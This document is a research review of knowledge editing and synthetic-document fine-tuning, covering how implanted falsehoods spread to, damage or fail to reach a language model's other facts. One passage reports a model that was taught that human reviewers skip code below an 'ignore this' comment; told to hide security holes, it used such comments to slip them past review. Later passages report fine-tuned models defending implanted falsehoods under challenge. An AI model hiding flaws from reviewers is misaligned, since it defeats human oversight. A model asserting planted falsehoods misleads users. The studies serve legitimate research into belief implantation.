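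*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested three weight-editing methods on 100 edits from the popular set. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT designed to leave other stored facts unchanged, and SUIT further restricts each edit to the features most relevant to it.

| Share of questions answered correctly | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
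| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With AlphaEdit and SUIT, the model always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the subject, but never when it had to identify the subject from a description. In the Messi example, it would answer "Inter Miami" when asked about "Leo Messi" but not when asked about "Argentina's captain at the 2022 World Cup".

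The exact zeros and ones may come from only a few questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also used 100 popular edits, on models that fill in gaps in text instead of writing from left to right. It warns that scores for different conditions cover different edits, because the benchmark counts only edits that worked. When the paper compared logical generalization on edits that had worked in both conditions, only nine edits were left for one model and eight for the other.

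In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) offer a possible explanation for the zeros that is unrelated to fame. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b on two kinds of invented fact. A model taught that John Doe lives in Tokyo should say that people in his city speak Japanese, which resembles compositionality I. A model taught that John Doe is the mayor of London should name him as the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge, which resembles compositionality II.

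A model processes a prompt through a series of layers, in a fixed order. In the first case, it needs the new fact early on, so that later layers can look up Tokyo's language. In the second, it must first work out that Tower Bridge is in London, and needs the new fact only after that. Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the 32 layers during training. They measured where the right answer ranked among the possible answers, with 0 as the top:

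| Layers frozen during training | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of Tower Bridge's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could still state the new facts with either group of layers frozen, but a fact stored only in the first 24 layers was of little use as the second step of an inference. Park and colleagues edited five early layers of Llama 3's 32. When a question describes Messi without naming him, the model may not identify him until after those layers.

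That account doesn't fit every result. Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2, also in an early part of the network, and it then averaged 37.7% on compositionality II. Some of those successes could have been intrusions, but the contrast with zero remains unexplained.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for other reasons why some edits have more effect than others. Across five editing methods, GPT-J changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also lost 64.7% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. Moderate key overlap between the edited fact and its consequences was associated with more correct changes, but very high overlap could be associated with fewer when the related facts needed different new answers. Consequences also followed more often when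 pretraining had closely linked the facts in the model's weights. These are correlations, and Huang and colleagues did not measure fame, which could affect all of these factors.

### What a famous answer could add

Suppose researchers implant the claim that the Space Needle is in Rome. A model that has learned a lot about Rome can infer that the tower is in Italy, that people around it speak Italian and that the Tiber flows through its city. If the claim names an obscure village instead, it has the same kinds of consequences, but the model may not have learned the village's river or even its country. It might still guess Italy from the look of the name, as models often did in PopQA, so asking only about the country would be a poor test.

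Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, show how much it matters that the model already knows something about the answer. In their first experiment, they taught models pairs of invented facts separately, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data covered 693 such pairs, with each question in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the combined question of where the first person's spouse was born, to teach the models to connect the two facts. The researchers then asked the combined question about the other 243.

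Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts. They often combined the facts correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. It did not help to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, or to train the model to represent the spouse internally when it read the combined question.

In a later experiment, only the first fact was invented. Llama 3 8B was trained, for example, on the claim that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. The second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, came from pretraining. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real facts from pretraining. Without writing any steps, it correctly answered about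 20% of the questions that required both facts.

A rough calculation suggests how much the answer's fame might matter. If the model could answer only when it knew the natural fact, it combined the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it knew that fact (20 divided by 65). Calderon and colleagues' results imply that Gemini 3 Pro could recall, without intermediate reasoning, about 84% of facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and 60% of those from the least viewed. A model with that recall that combined facts at the same rate would draw about 26% of the consequences of a famous answer and 18% of those of an obscure one. These figures come from different models and different kinds of fact, so they only illustrate the likely size of the effect.

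Fame could also make it easier for a model to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to give Hay's name as an answer, but the combined question requires it to use Hay to look up another fact. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at looking up facts about Scala or Finland, but none for an invented Hay. A little-known village would fall in between. Balesni and colleagues did not test this idea, and they found it surprising that one natural fact made such a difference.

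Their two experiments do not test the effect of fame, though, because they compare invented answers with real ones rather than obscure real answers with famous ones. The experiments also differ in how the model learned the second fact. Accuracy varied considerably between kinds of answer, but those kinds differ in much more than fame.

Feng and colleagues' second set of experiments gives a reason to expect that practice at drawing consequences matters. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that if Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that saw the "dax" statements before or alongside the "wug" statements could later infer "wug" statements about new people. Models that saw all the "wug" statements first were much worse at this, even though they had learned the same statements. Feng and colleagues conclude that a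 model learns to draw consequences when it is trained on the implications of facts it already knows.

If so, a famous city should have an advantage, since pretraining text contains many implications of people living there. But the experiment tested new people with the same cities as in training, so it can't show whether a model that has learned to get from Tokyo to its animal could do the same for a city it has rarely seen. Feng and colleagues did not compare famous cities with obscure ones.

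The skill may also take a very large amount of pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models only began to answer simple two-step questions about birth years without writing out the steps in its largest runs, which used 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text. Even these models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

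Training documents can make up for an obscure answer by including facts about it. In another of Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 could combine two invented facts without writing out intermediate steps if the facts had appeared in the same training documents. Documents that place the Space Needle in an unknown village could therefore also mention the village's country and river. The model would then learn some of the consequences directly, without needing to know anything about the village beforehand.

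### Facts that a model knows but cannot build on

A model may know a lot about a famous answer without using that knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish "active" facts, which support further learning, from "inert" ones, which the model can only recall. They replaced the answers to a known relation with arbitrary labels, so that the emblem of every European place was the crab and the emblem of every Asian place was the zebra. They trained models on some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested them on the rest. After learning that the emblem of Paris is a crab, a model could use its knowledge of continents to give Munich the same emblem.

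Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how easily a linear formula could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's internal representation of the place before training. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the 11 models, which had 2 to 27 billion weights. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze allowed for how well the model recalled the relation, how many subjects and answers the relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

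So two relations whose subjects are equally famous can differ greatly in how well a model builds on them. Fame may still have a separate effect, because Mehri and Schütze compared whole relations rather than famous and obscure subjects within the same relation. Giving Munich a crab is also a guess from a pattern, not a warranted consequence, so the result may not fully apply to implanted falsehoods.

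Liu and colleagues' second test supports the same conclusion. Many RippleEdits questions require facts the model lacks, such as the names of Keir Starmer's siblings, so the researchers built a new test around well-known entities. In one example, an invented man named Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and died in China. The model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. With their method, the model answered 64.0% of such questions correctly when the method's second network had trained on the same entities and relations, but only 17.7% in the hardest setting, where both were new to that network. The answers were well known in both cases, so familiar answers alone were not enough for the model to draw the consequences.

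## Do changes to well-known facts damage more of what a model knows?

Teaching a model one falsehood can damage its knowledge of many other facts, and it seems to damage well-known facts the most. Weaker evidence suggests that changing a well-known fact also does more damage than changing a less well-known one. Both findings come mainly from Zhang and colleagues, who implanted falsehoods one at a time and counted the resulting errors in other facts.

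"Popular" in their work describes the answer being replaced, not the new answer. If a model learns that Taylor Swift discovered lysozyme, the popularity that counts is Alexander Fleming's, and it would be the same if the falsehood named someone obscure. The results therefore can't show whether a falsehood spreads further when its new answer is famous.

They also don't measure how often the falsehood itself appears elsewhere, because they count flips to any wrong answer, not just the target answer.

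### A graph of 432,562 facts

To see which facts a change damages, Zhang and colleagues built FACTPROP, a network of 100,015 entities joined by 432,562 facts of 39 kinds, each pointing from a subject to an answer. They started from a few reliable facts, such as that Mojang Studios developed Minecraft. A DeepSeek language model then proposed more facts about the entities collected so far and wrote a question for each fact. The researchers kept only facts they could confirm in Wikidata, and left out questions with several right answers, such as the name of someone's child, because a new but correct answer would have looked like an error.

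An answer's popularity is the number of arrows that point to it in the graph, and the United States has the most. According to the dataset page for *FACTPROP*, Apple the company has 467 arrows and apple the fruit has 4, and the count excludes 75,357 stored facts that are reversed versions. An entity's count could be split, because 5,037 Wikidata entries match more than one label in the graph.

This kind of popularity overlaps only partly with fame. It correlates at 0.41 with how often a name occurs in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and at 0.26 with page views. ESPN and Dell Technologies each have at least 15 arrows, though each name occurs only once in the sample.

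The experiments used three Qwen models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, and a Gemma model with 31 billion. For each update, Zhang and colleagues replaced a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon instead of Paris for the capital of France. They fine-tuned the model on the mixture of question-and-answer pairs described earlier, 150 of which state the falsehood.

They then tested up to 30 other facts at each distance from the updated fact, from one to five links. Two facts are linked if they share an entity. For example, the capital of France and the location of the Eiffel Tower share Paris. They worded each question the same way before and after the update.

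### Popular answers are easier to dislodge

In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with unpopular ones, even when the update itself had displaced an unpopular answer. The test covers only facts that the model got right at the start, so this result does not conflict with the fact that models answer questions about obscure entities less accurately.

That filter could explain part of the result. A model that has never learned where a small town is may correctly guess "the United States", but hardly any model would get "Palikir" right by guessing. The popular answers that pass the filter therefore probably include more lucky guesses, which should be easier to change than stored facts. A fairer comparison would match popular and unpopular answers on the model's confidence before the update.

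The kind of question could matter too. Popular answers are presumably often countries or languages, while unpopular ones are more often people or companies. Zhang and colleagues accept that the frequency of a relation may contribute, and suggest comparing answers within the same relation.

A smaller experiment found no effect of popularity. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the identification codes of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms. The model already knew 43 codes, 22 of them in the training set. It got 24 of the 43 wrong at some point during 20 passes through the data. Three measures of popularity, based on biomedical papers and gene annotations, did not predict which ones. The model was much less likely to get a known code wrong if it was in the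 training set.

With only 43 facts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each code also belongs to a single term, so no code could serve as a common guess. If lucky guesses explain why popular answers are fragile, the effect should disappear here.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), a general edit to a model's weights, aimed at no particular fact, changed answers about frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, less than answers about rarer ones. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two are compatible because a frequent relation can have obscure answers.

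### Does changing a popular fact do more damage?

Zhang and colleagues also report that updates displacing popular answers generally caused more flips elsewhere. The pattern was clear and consistent only in the Qwen model with 9 billion weights, and in the other three it varied from one distance to the next. For unpopular updates, they left out results at a distance of one link because too few facts lay that close.

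Even the 9-billion-weight model did not always show the pattern. The paper's test of a remedy, described below, includes a condition without the remedy, with ten updates in each group. The last column averages the published rates without the closest distance:

| Popularity of the displaced answer | Average flip rate, one to five links | Average flip rate, two to five links |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80.5% | 77.9% |
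| Middling | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| Unpopular | 85.1% | 81.4% |

Here the unpopular updates did the most damage. With only ten updates per group, chance could account for the order. But chance could also account for a difference of this size in the expected direction, so this second finding is much less secure than the first.

### How much of the damage is general?

An average flip rate of about 80% is surprisingly high for a single falsehood. Without the remedy, the 9-billion-weight model lost 93.9% of the tested facts one link away from the falsehood, and still lost 74.6% of those five links away. Facts five links apart can have little to do with each other. For example, a short chain joins a village in Ohio to a film made in California because both are connected to the United States. If errors mainly spread along the links, they should have become much rarer with distance. The small decline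 suggests that the training damaged most of what the model knew, and close neighbours somewhat more.

The rates differ greatly between models. Pooled across the main experiments, they were 37.7% for the smallest Qwen model, 52.4% for the middle one, 33.6% for the largest, and 21.3% for Gemma. The paper does not explain why the middle Qwen model lost 52% of facts in this analysis and 80% in the other.

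Zhang and colleagues planned a check for general damage. They set aside 50 factual questions unrelated to the updates or their neighbourhoods, reasoning that stable performance on these would rule out a general collapse, but they do not report the scores. If the 9-billion-weight model kept nearly all of these answers, distance in the graph must matter a great deal. If it lost 70% of them, the flip rate at five links would be no higher than the background rate.

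Another of their experiments suggests that the background rate can be very high. They trained models on 100 falsehoods at once and tested them on facts that shared no entity with any of the falsehoods. With falsehoods from CounterFact, the 9-billion-weight Qwen model lost 89.9% of those facts and Gemma lost 76.5%. With falsehoods from MQuAKE, Qwen lost 89.7% but Gemma only 9.3%. These losses did not require a shared entity, though training on 100 falsehoods may do more general damage than training on one.

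The model may not have erased all these facts. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that recall of old facts collapses in the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, before the model has learned much about them. Longer training with some old facts mixed in partly restores that recall. The updates by Zhang and colleagues lasted at most about 1,300 steps, so some of their flips could come from a similar early collapse. Their scoring ignored punctuation and capitals and accepted alternative names, but otherwise required an exact match, so a model that began to answer in full sentences would have been marked wrong even if it had forgotten nothing.

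General damage to the models wouldn't invalidate the finding about popular answers, because the popular and unpopular facts were tested in the same damaged models. But it would change the explanation. Popularity would then predict which facts are fragile under any kind of damage, and errors would not need to spread from one fact to another to explain the finding.

### Similar names and shifts in attention

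Confusion between similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, seems to explain few of the flips. Zhang and colleagues compared the spelling of the updated entity with that of the neighbouring one across about 139,000 pairs. When the names were nearly identical, 63.5% of facts flipped, compared with about 35% when they had little in common, but nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the pairs. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, similar spelling did not predict flips.

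However, spelling is a poor guide to key overlap, the kind of similarity that Kaplan and colleagues blame for collateral errors. A model could represent "lysozyme" and "pepsin" similarly even though they are spelled differently. Ruling out overlap would require measuring the models' internal representations.

Zhang and colleagues did look inside three of the models, at attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. For each question one link from the update, they measured how much attention the final attention layer they examined paid to the entity's name, relative to the name's share of the tokens. The table gives the average size of the change after an update:

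| Model | Popular answer displaced | Unpopular answer displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion weights | 0.956 | 0.851 |
| Qwen, 9 billion weights | 0.421 | 0.187 |
| Gemma, 31 billion weights | 0.139 | 0.102 |

In all three models, updates to popular facts changed attention more than updates to less popular ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many facts share the pathways used to retrieve popular ones, so changing those pathways disturbs more of the model's knowledge.

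The pattern did not last beyond one link. At two links, unpopular updates caused a larger change than popular ones in the smallest Qwen model (0.754 against 0.476) and in Gemma (0.093 against 0.083). Since flips were common at every distance, attention shifts of this kind can't explain most of them. Some shift was to be expected anyway, because the added weights that Zhang and colleagues trained are inside the attention mechanism.

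### Protecting popular facts

If popular facts are fragile, protecting them during an update might help. In popularity anchoring, Zhang and colleagues pick a set of questions with popular answers, the anchors, from parts of the graph away from the update. While the model learns the falsehood, training also penalises any change in its answers to the anchors:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + 0.1 × (sum of the differences from the original model's probabilities on the anchors)

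This resembles the self-distillation used by Kaplan and colleagues, except that it protects only a small, chosen set of questions. With 100 anchors, the average flip rate in the 9-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 79.8% to 68.0%. Even five anchors helped. The table compares popular anchors with other choices, first for single updates and then for batches of 100:

| Anchors | Single updates, Qwen | CounterFact, Qwen | CounterFact, Gemma | MQuAKE, Qwen | MQuAKE, Gemma |
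|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 89.9% | 76.5% | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Random | 74.7% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 48.3% | 35.1% |
| Unpopular answers | 71.6% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 17.5% |
| Questions similar to the updates | not tested | 79.6% | 77.7% | 50.7% | 8.2% |
| Popular answers | 68.0% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 41.4% | 6.2% |

Popular anchors had the lowest rate in every column, but even with them the model lost about two-thirds of the tested facts after a single update. At a distance of three links, however, unpopular anchors did slightly better, with 67.8% against 69.5%.

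Some of the other figures are hard to explain. For single updates, random anchors did worse than unpopular ones, though they should do better if protection depends on an anchor's popularity. On MQuAKE, Gemma lost more facts with random or unpopular anchors than with none, and there is no obvious reason for a penalty on changing old answers to almost quadruple the losses. The results may vary a lot between runs or choices of anchors, which would also make the advantage of popular anchors less certain.

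### Earlier evidence from knowledge editing

Before this work, researchers mostly asked whether an edit to a popular fact would last. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the false statements in CounterFact by three measures of popularity and applied two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. When a question used the same wording as the edit, popularity made little difference. When the question was rephrased, edits to the most popular facts failed more often. The table shows roughly how far their success fell below the average:

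| Measure of popularity | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page | 14% | 11% |
| Connection: the subject's links in Wikidata | 21% | 13% |
| Co-occurrence: two-step paths in Wikidata between subject and answer | 9% | 7% |

An edited model can also return to its old answer in conversation. The researchers made 50 successful edits to a Llama 2 model and had GPT-4 chat with it about related topics. In 38% of the chats, the model gave its original answer at some point. In one, it first said that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, but its answers became confused after it mentioned that Dawkins is a biologist. A well-known fact probably has more related facts that could lead a model back to it, although the paper does not break down the chats by popularity.

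Standard tests may understate the problem, because many of their facts are obscure. Entities in the editing tests typically had a few hundred monthly page views, compared with tens of thousands for those in ordinary question-answering tests. For 16% of the CounterFact statements, the unedited model gave the true answer no higher probability than the false one, so there was little existing knowledge to replace.

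*LMEnt* later found a similar resistance to false statements in a prompt. Models accepted the false answer most readily when the true one had rarely appeared with the subject in the training text, and how often the false answer had appeared with the subject mattered less. Both results concern how hard it is to displace the original answer, and neither paper measures damage to other facts.

Two other papers connect popularity with wider damage, but they use the word in different senses. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorted entries in a machine-written graph into broad concepts, subtopics and specific items. Edits to the broader or more central entries were harder to make and altered more related facts than intended. Breadth differs from fame, though, since a specific item such as the Eiffel Tower can be better known than a broad concept.

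Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on invented facts about 200 entities, then changed individual facts with ROME. When a few entities had far more links than the rest, as in real life, the correlation between a subject's number of links and the overall loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94. When links were spread more evenly, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.33.

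Much of this could be because some subjects have more facts to lose. The edits destroyed between 43% and 83% of the other facts about the same subject, depending on the model, but less than 1% of the facts that shared only the relation. A subject with 100 facts would therefore lose more of them than a subject with ten, even if both lost the same share. Flip rates avoid this problem because they measure the share of facts lost, but a popular update could still cause more errors in total even if its flip rate were no higher.

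### When obscure facts do the harm

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned models on true facts rather than falsehoods and tested them on other questions. Accuracy was 5–10% lower after training on lesser-known facts than after training on well-known ones.

Their most careful test used the same answers for popular and obscure subjects. The researchers took PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them in half by the popularity of the subject. The more popular half included Chrysler, whose page had 55,586 views, and the other included a place called Robinson, whose page had 142. They then tested Llama on questions with other answers, so that it could not succeed by repeating the three it had just seen.

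The model answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly after training on the well-known half, and 37.4% after training on the obscure half. It answered 20.1% correctly without fine-tuning, so training on the obscure half also improved accuracy, but by less. The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions. Training on well-known facts gave better results on the less popular ones.

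The same pattern held on history questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Llama scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half of the facts, 58.8% after training on all of them and 55.6% after training on the lesser-known half.

Ghosal and colleagues think that training on obscure facts leads a model to ignore the subject. A model that has stored little about Edwin Wallock can learn to answer "actor" from the word "occupation" alone. They think it then does the same for people whose occupations it has stored. Consistent with this, the models trained on obscure facts put less attention on the subject's name.

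Much of the lost knowledge seems to be recoverable. In *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.3% of test questions correctly after training on facts it already knew and 28.3% after training on facts it didn't. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the scores rose to 43.5% and 41.6%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to about 2. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' tests with worked examples in the prompt would show how many of their flipped facts the models could still recall.

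### How all of these results can hold

The most important difference is that Ghosal and colleagues trained models on true statements, while Zhang and colleagues trained them on false ones. Training on a true statement about a well-known subject rewards a model for using what it has stored, whereas training on a false one penalises it for doing so.

The theory that Ghosal and colleagues worked out for a very simple model, with a single layer, makes this more exact. Let S(y) be the score that the subject's name alone gives to answer y, and p(y) the model's current probability for that answer. When the model trains on answer a, the subject's relevance is

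R_subject = S(a) − Σ p(y) S(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The wording of the question has a relevance too, R_question, defined in the same way from the scores that the wording gives. Each training step shifts attention towards the subject in proportion to R_subject − R_question. If the difference is negative, attention moves away from the subject, and it does so for every question of that kind.

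Ghosal and colleagues applied this only to true statements, but the formula also works for false ones. Suppose the subject's name gives the true answer a score of 6 for a well-known fact and 1 for an obscure one, and gives every other answer 0. Suppose also that the model currently gives the true answer a probability of 50%, and that R_question is 1 throughout. These numbers are invented:

| Training statement | R_subject | R_subject − R_question |
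|---|---|---|
| True, about a well-known fact | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 |
| True, about an obscure fact | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| False, about an obscure fact | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −1.5 |
| False, about a well-known fact | 0 − 3 = −3 | −4 |

Ghosal and colleagues found that, among true statements, those about obscure facts do the harm. Zhang and colleagues report that false statements do more harm to the 9-billion-weight Qwen model when they concern well-known facts. Because the first result concerns true statements and the second false ones, one mechanism could produce both.

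The formula has not been tested on falsehoods, though. It depends on how strongly the model has stored the particular fact, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted how many facts share its answer. "The United States" is a very popular answer, but a model may have only weakly stored the fact that a particular village is there. The formula also predicts that attention to the subject should fall, but their attention measurements can't test this because they give only the size of each change, not its direction.

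The trouble with rephrased edits may have a related explanation. A model's training data probably states a well-known fact in many wordings, so an edit made through one wording may not change the model's answers to the others. Zhang and colleagues trained on 150 question-and-answer pairs per falsehood, which should extend the change to more wordings but may also require a larger change to the model. In most of the models that Takahashi and colleagues tested, edits that changed the subject's internal representation more also did more damage, although one model showed no such link. An edit to a well-known fact might therefore either fail on new wordings or succeed but do more damage to other facts.

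How recently the model learned a fact also matters. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) found that models easily lose newly memorised facts when later fine-tuning teaches them more facts, and lose fewer when it teaches code, mathematics or chat. Zhang and colleagues instead tested facts that the models already knew from earlier training. A model may find an obscure fact hard to learn and easy to lose soon afterwards, but may retain it quite firmly if it has survived all of pretraining.

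## Are implausible falsehoods believed less deeply and used in fewer settings?

Blatant falsehoods implanted in language models take hold less firmly than plausible ones, and models use the blatant ones less consistently. The difference is clearest between claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, and all milder falsehoods. Technical falsehoods and invented news events often take hold firmly enough for a model to act on them and defend them.

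In early work on weight editing, Ge and colleagues found that answers that were improbable before an edit tended to stay less probable after it. The link was loose, since even in their strongest correlation the starting probability accounted for only about 41% of the variation. Later studies have examined whether a model also acts on an implanted claim and keeps to it under pressure.

### Using a law of gravity and then rejecting it

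Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, implanted 12 falsehoods, usually by training a model on about 40,000 documents for each. Their main model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four of the falsehoods described events after the model's training data ended, four changed the details of earlier events, and four were "egregious". In their strictest test, the prompt described both the false version and the true one, and the model had to reason about which was more likely. The less plausible the group of falsehoods, the less often the model chose the false version.

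One of the egregious claims was that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. Doubling the distance between two objects would then cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. After training, Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but identified it as wrong when the prompt presented both laws.

The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law may be fragile because it conflicts with much of what the model has learned about the solar system. Under such a law, a planet nudged slightly off a circular orbit would spiral into its star or drift away. A false detail about a golfer's contract, by contrast, contradicts only a few news reports.

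A model may also use a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it, then told the model to hide security holes in its code. The model sometimes placed such comments above the code, even though it almost always recognised the claim as false in the comparison test. Putting the claim in the prompt instead had the same effect, so this result did not depend on training. For other implausible claims, training worked much better than a prompt, but for plausible claims a prompt worked as well or better.

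### Baking cakes at 450 °F

Slocum and colleagues developed these tests into a measure they call belief depth. They check whether the model uses a claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally the same way it represents true statements.

The experiment used 24 claims, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other three grades. The egregious claims vary widely. One is that bakers preheat their ovens to 450 °F for cakes, instead of 350 °F. Others are that the Berlin Wall was a hoax and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The paper's list of false events set after the training data ended includes a real one, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, so either the list or the experiment contains an error.

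The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 prompts designed to make the claim convincing, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Weight editing.** They broke the description of the false world into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** They trained the model on 40,000 documents about the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

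To test whether a model used the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, or asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the temperature. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. Another language model then judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and they excluded ambiguous answers.

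Prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, but they used egregious claims less reliably, at least in practical tasks such as writing code. Some egregious claims still affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

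Weight editing did poorly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, and making more edits per claim did not consistently help.

How widely a model uses a claim also depends on the variety of the training documents. When Slocum and colleagues used more prompts to generate the same number of documents (40,000), the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the claim much more in indirect tests. A model might therefore use a less plausible claim that appears in textbooks, news stories and recipes in more settings than a plausible one that appears only in paraphrases of one description.

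### Holding out against a challenge

The fine-tuned models also kept asserting most of their false claims when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. It still answered that the amendment had passed, and added details about the amendment's effects from the training documents. A model given the claim only in its prompt corrected its answer.

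This pattern held for most of the claims. In four-turn debates where a second model pointed out contradictions, the fine-tuned models usually maintained their claims and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, whereas prompted models often conceded.

Egregious claims held up less well. When asked to find the error in a passage that supported the implanted claim, the models usually failed for plausible claims but succeeded for the least plausible ones. As in Haiku, the inverse cube law passed one test and failed another. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning made models reliably choose egregious claims when the prompt described both the true world and the false one.

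More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, and had it generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one answer about cakes, it mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but still gave 450 °F. Models switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in no more than about 10% of answers. These switches were usually towards the truth for egregious claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

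### How the model represents the claim

A model could defend a claim while still representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues checked for this with a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. They fitted it on statements unrelated to the implanted claims. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probe classified the false version as true and the original fact as false for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

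The researchers gave a second probe a harder task. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. They fitted the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it failed on all five about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about slightly earlier events.

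Less plausible claims therefore leave a more recognisable trace, but this trace need not be disbelief. The machine-written documents use words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to rely partly on whether a statement is presented as normal or unusual. Documents claiming the Berlin Wall was a hoax may well express more surprise than documents about the collapse of an Estonian coalition. If so, the probe might be detecting the style of the documents instead of the falsity of the claim. Including implanted true claims reduces this problem, but only if their documents express as much surprise as those for the false claims.

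### Predicting which claims will take hold

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents to test how much text it takes to implant a false claim. Models usually began to give answers consistent with the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, models already often affirmed the technical falsehoods and false recent events when asked directly. Training on more documents continued to strengthen belief in the egregious claims.

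Implausible claims also benefited more from varied documents. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same amount of training, agreement with plausible claims fell little. Agreement with the egregious claim about code comments fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.

Slocum and colleagues then tried to predict success from their two numerical measures of plausibility. The model's own rating from 1 to 10 was a fairly weak predictor. A better predictor was the average log-probability that the unmodified model gave to each claim's false answers in two-answer questions. On most tests, an S-shaped curve fitted to these averages accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims (r² near 0.6).

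It is unclear why the rating did worse. A ten-point scale may be too coarse to separate claims that a model rates as obviously false, while their log-probabilities can still differ. The rating also measures how the model assesses a claim in the abstract, whereas the two-answer questions test which answer it would choose.

The 0.6 calls for caution because it comes from only 24 claims, and some of the same multiple-choice questions were also used to measure success. A model that already preferred the false answer would score well even if training did nothing. This could have happened with events after the training data ended, because the researchers had picked surprising true events, so the false versions often seemed more likely. A better test of depth would try to predict how much training changes the answers, or how well claims that score the same on direct questions survive a challenge.

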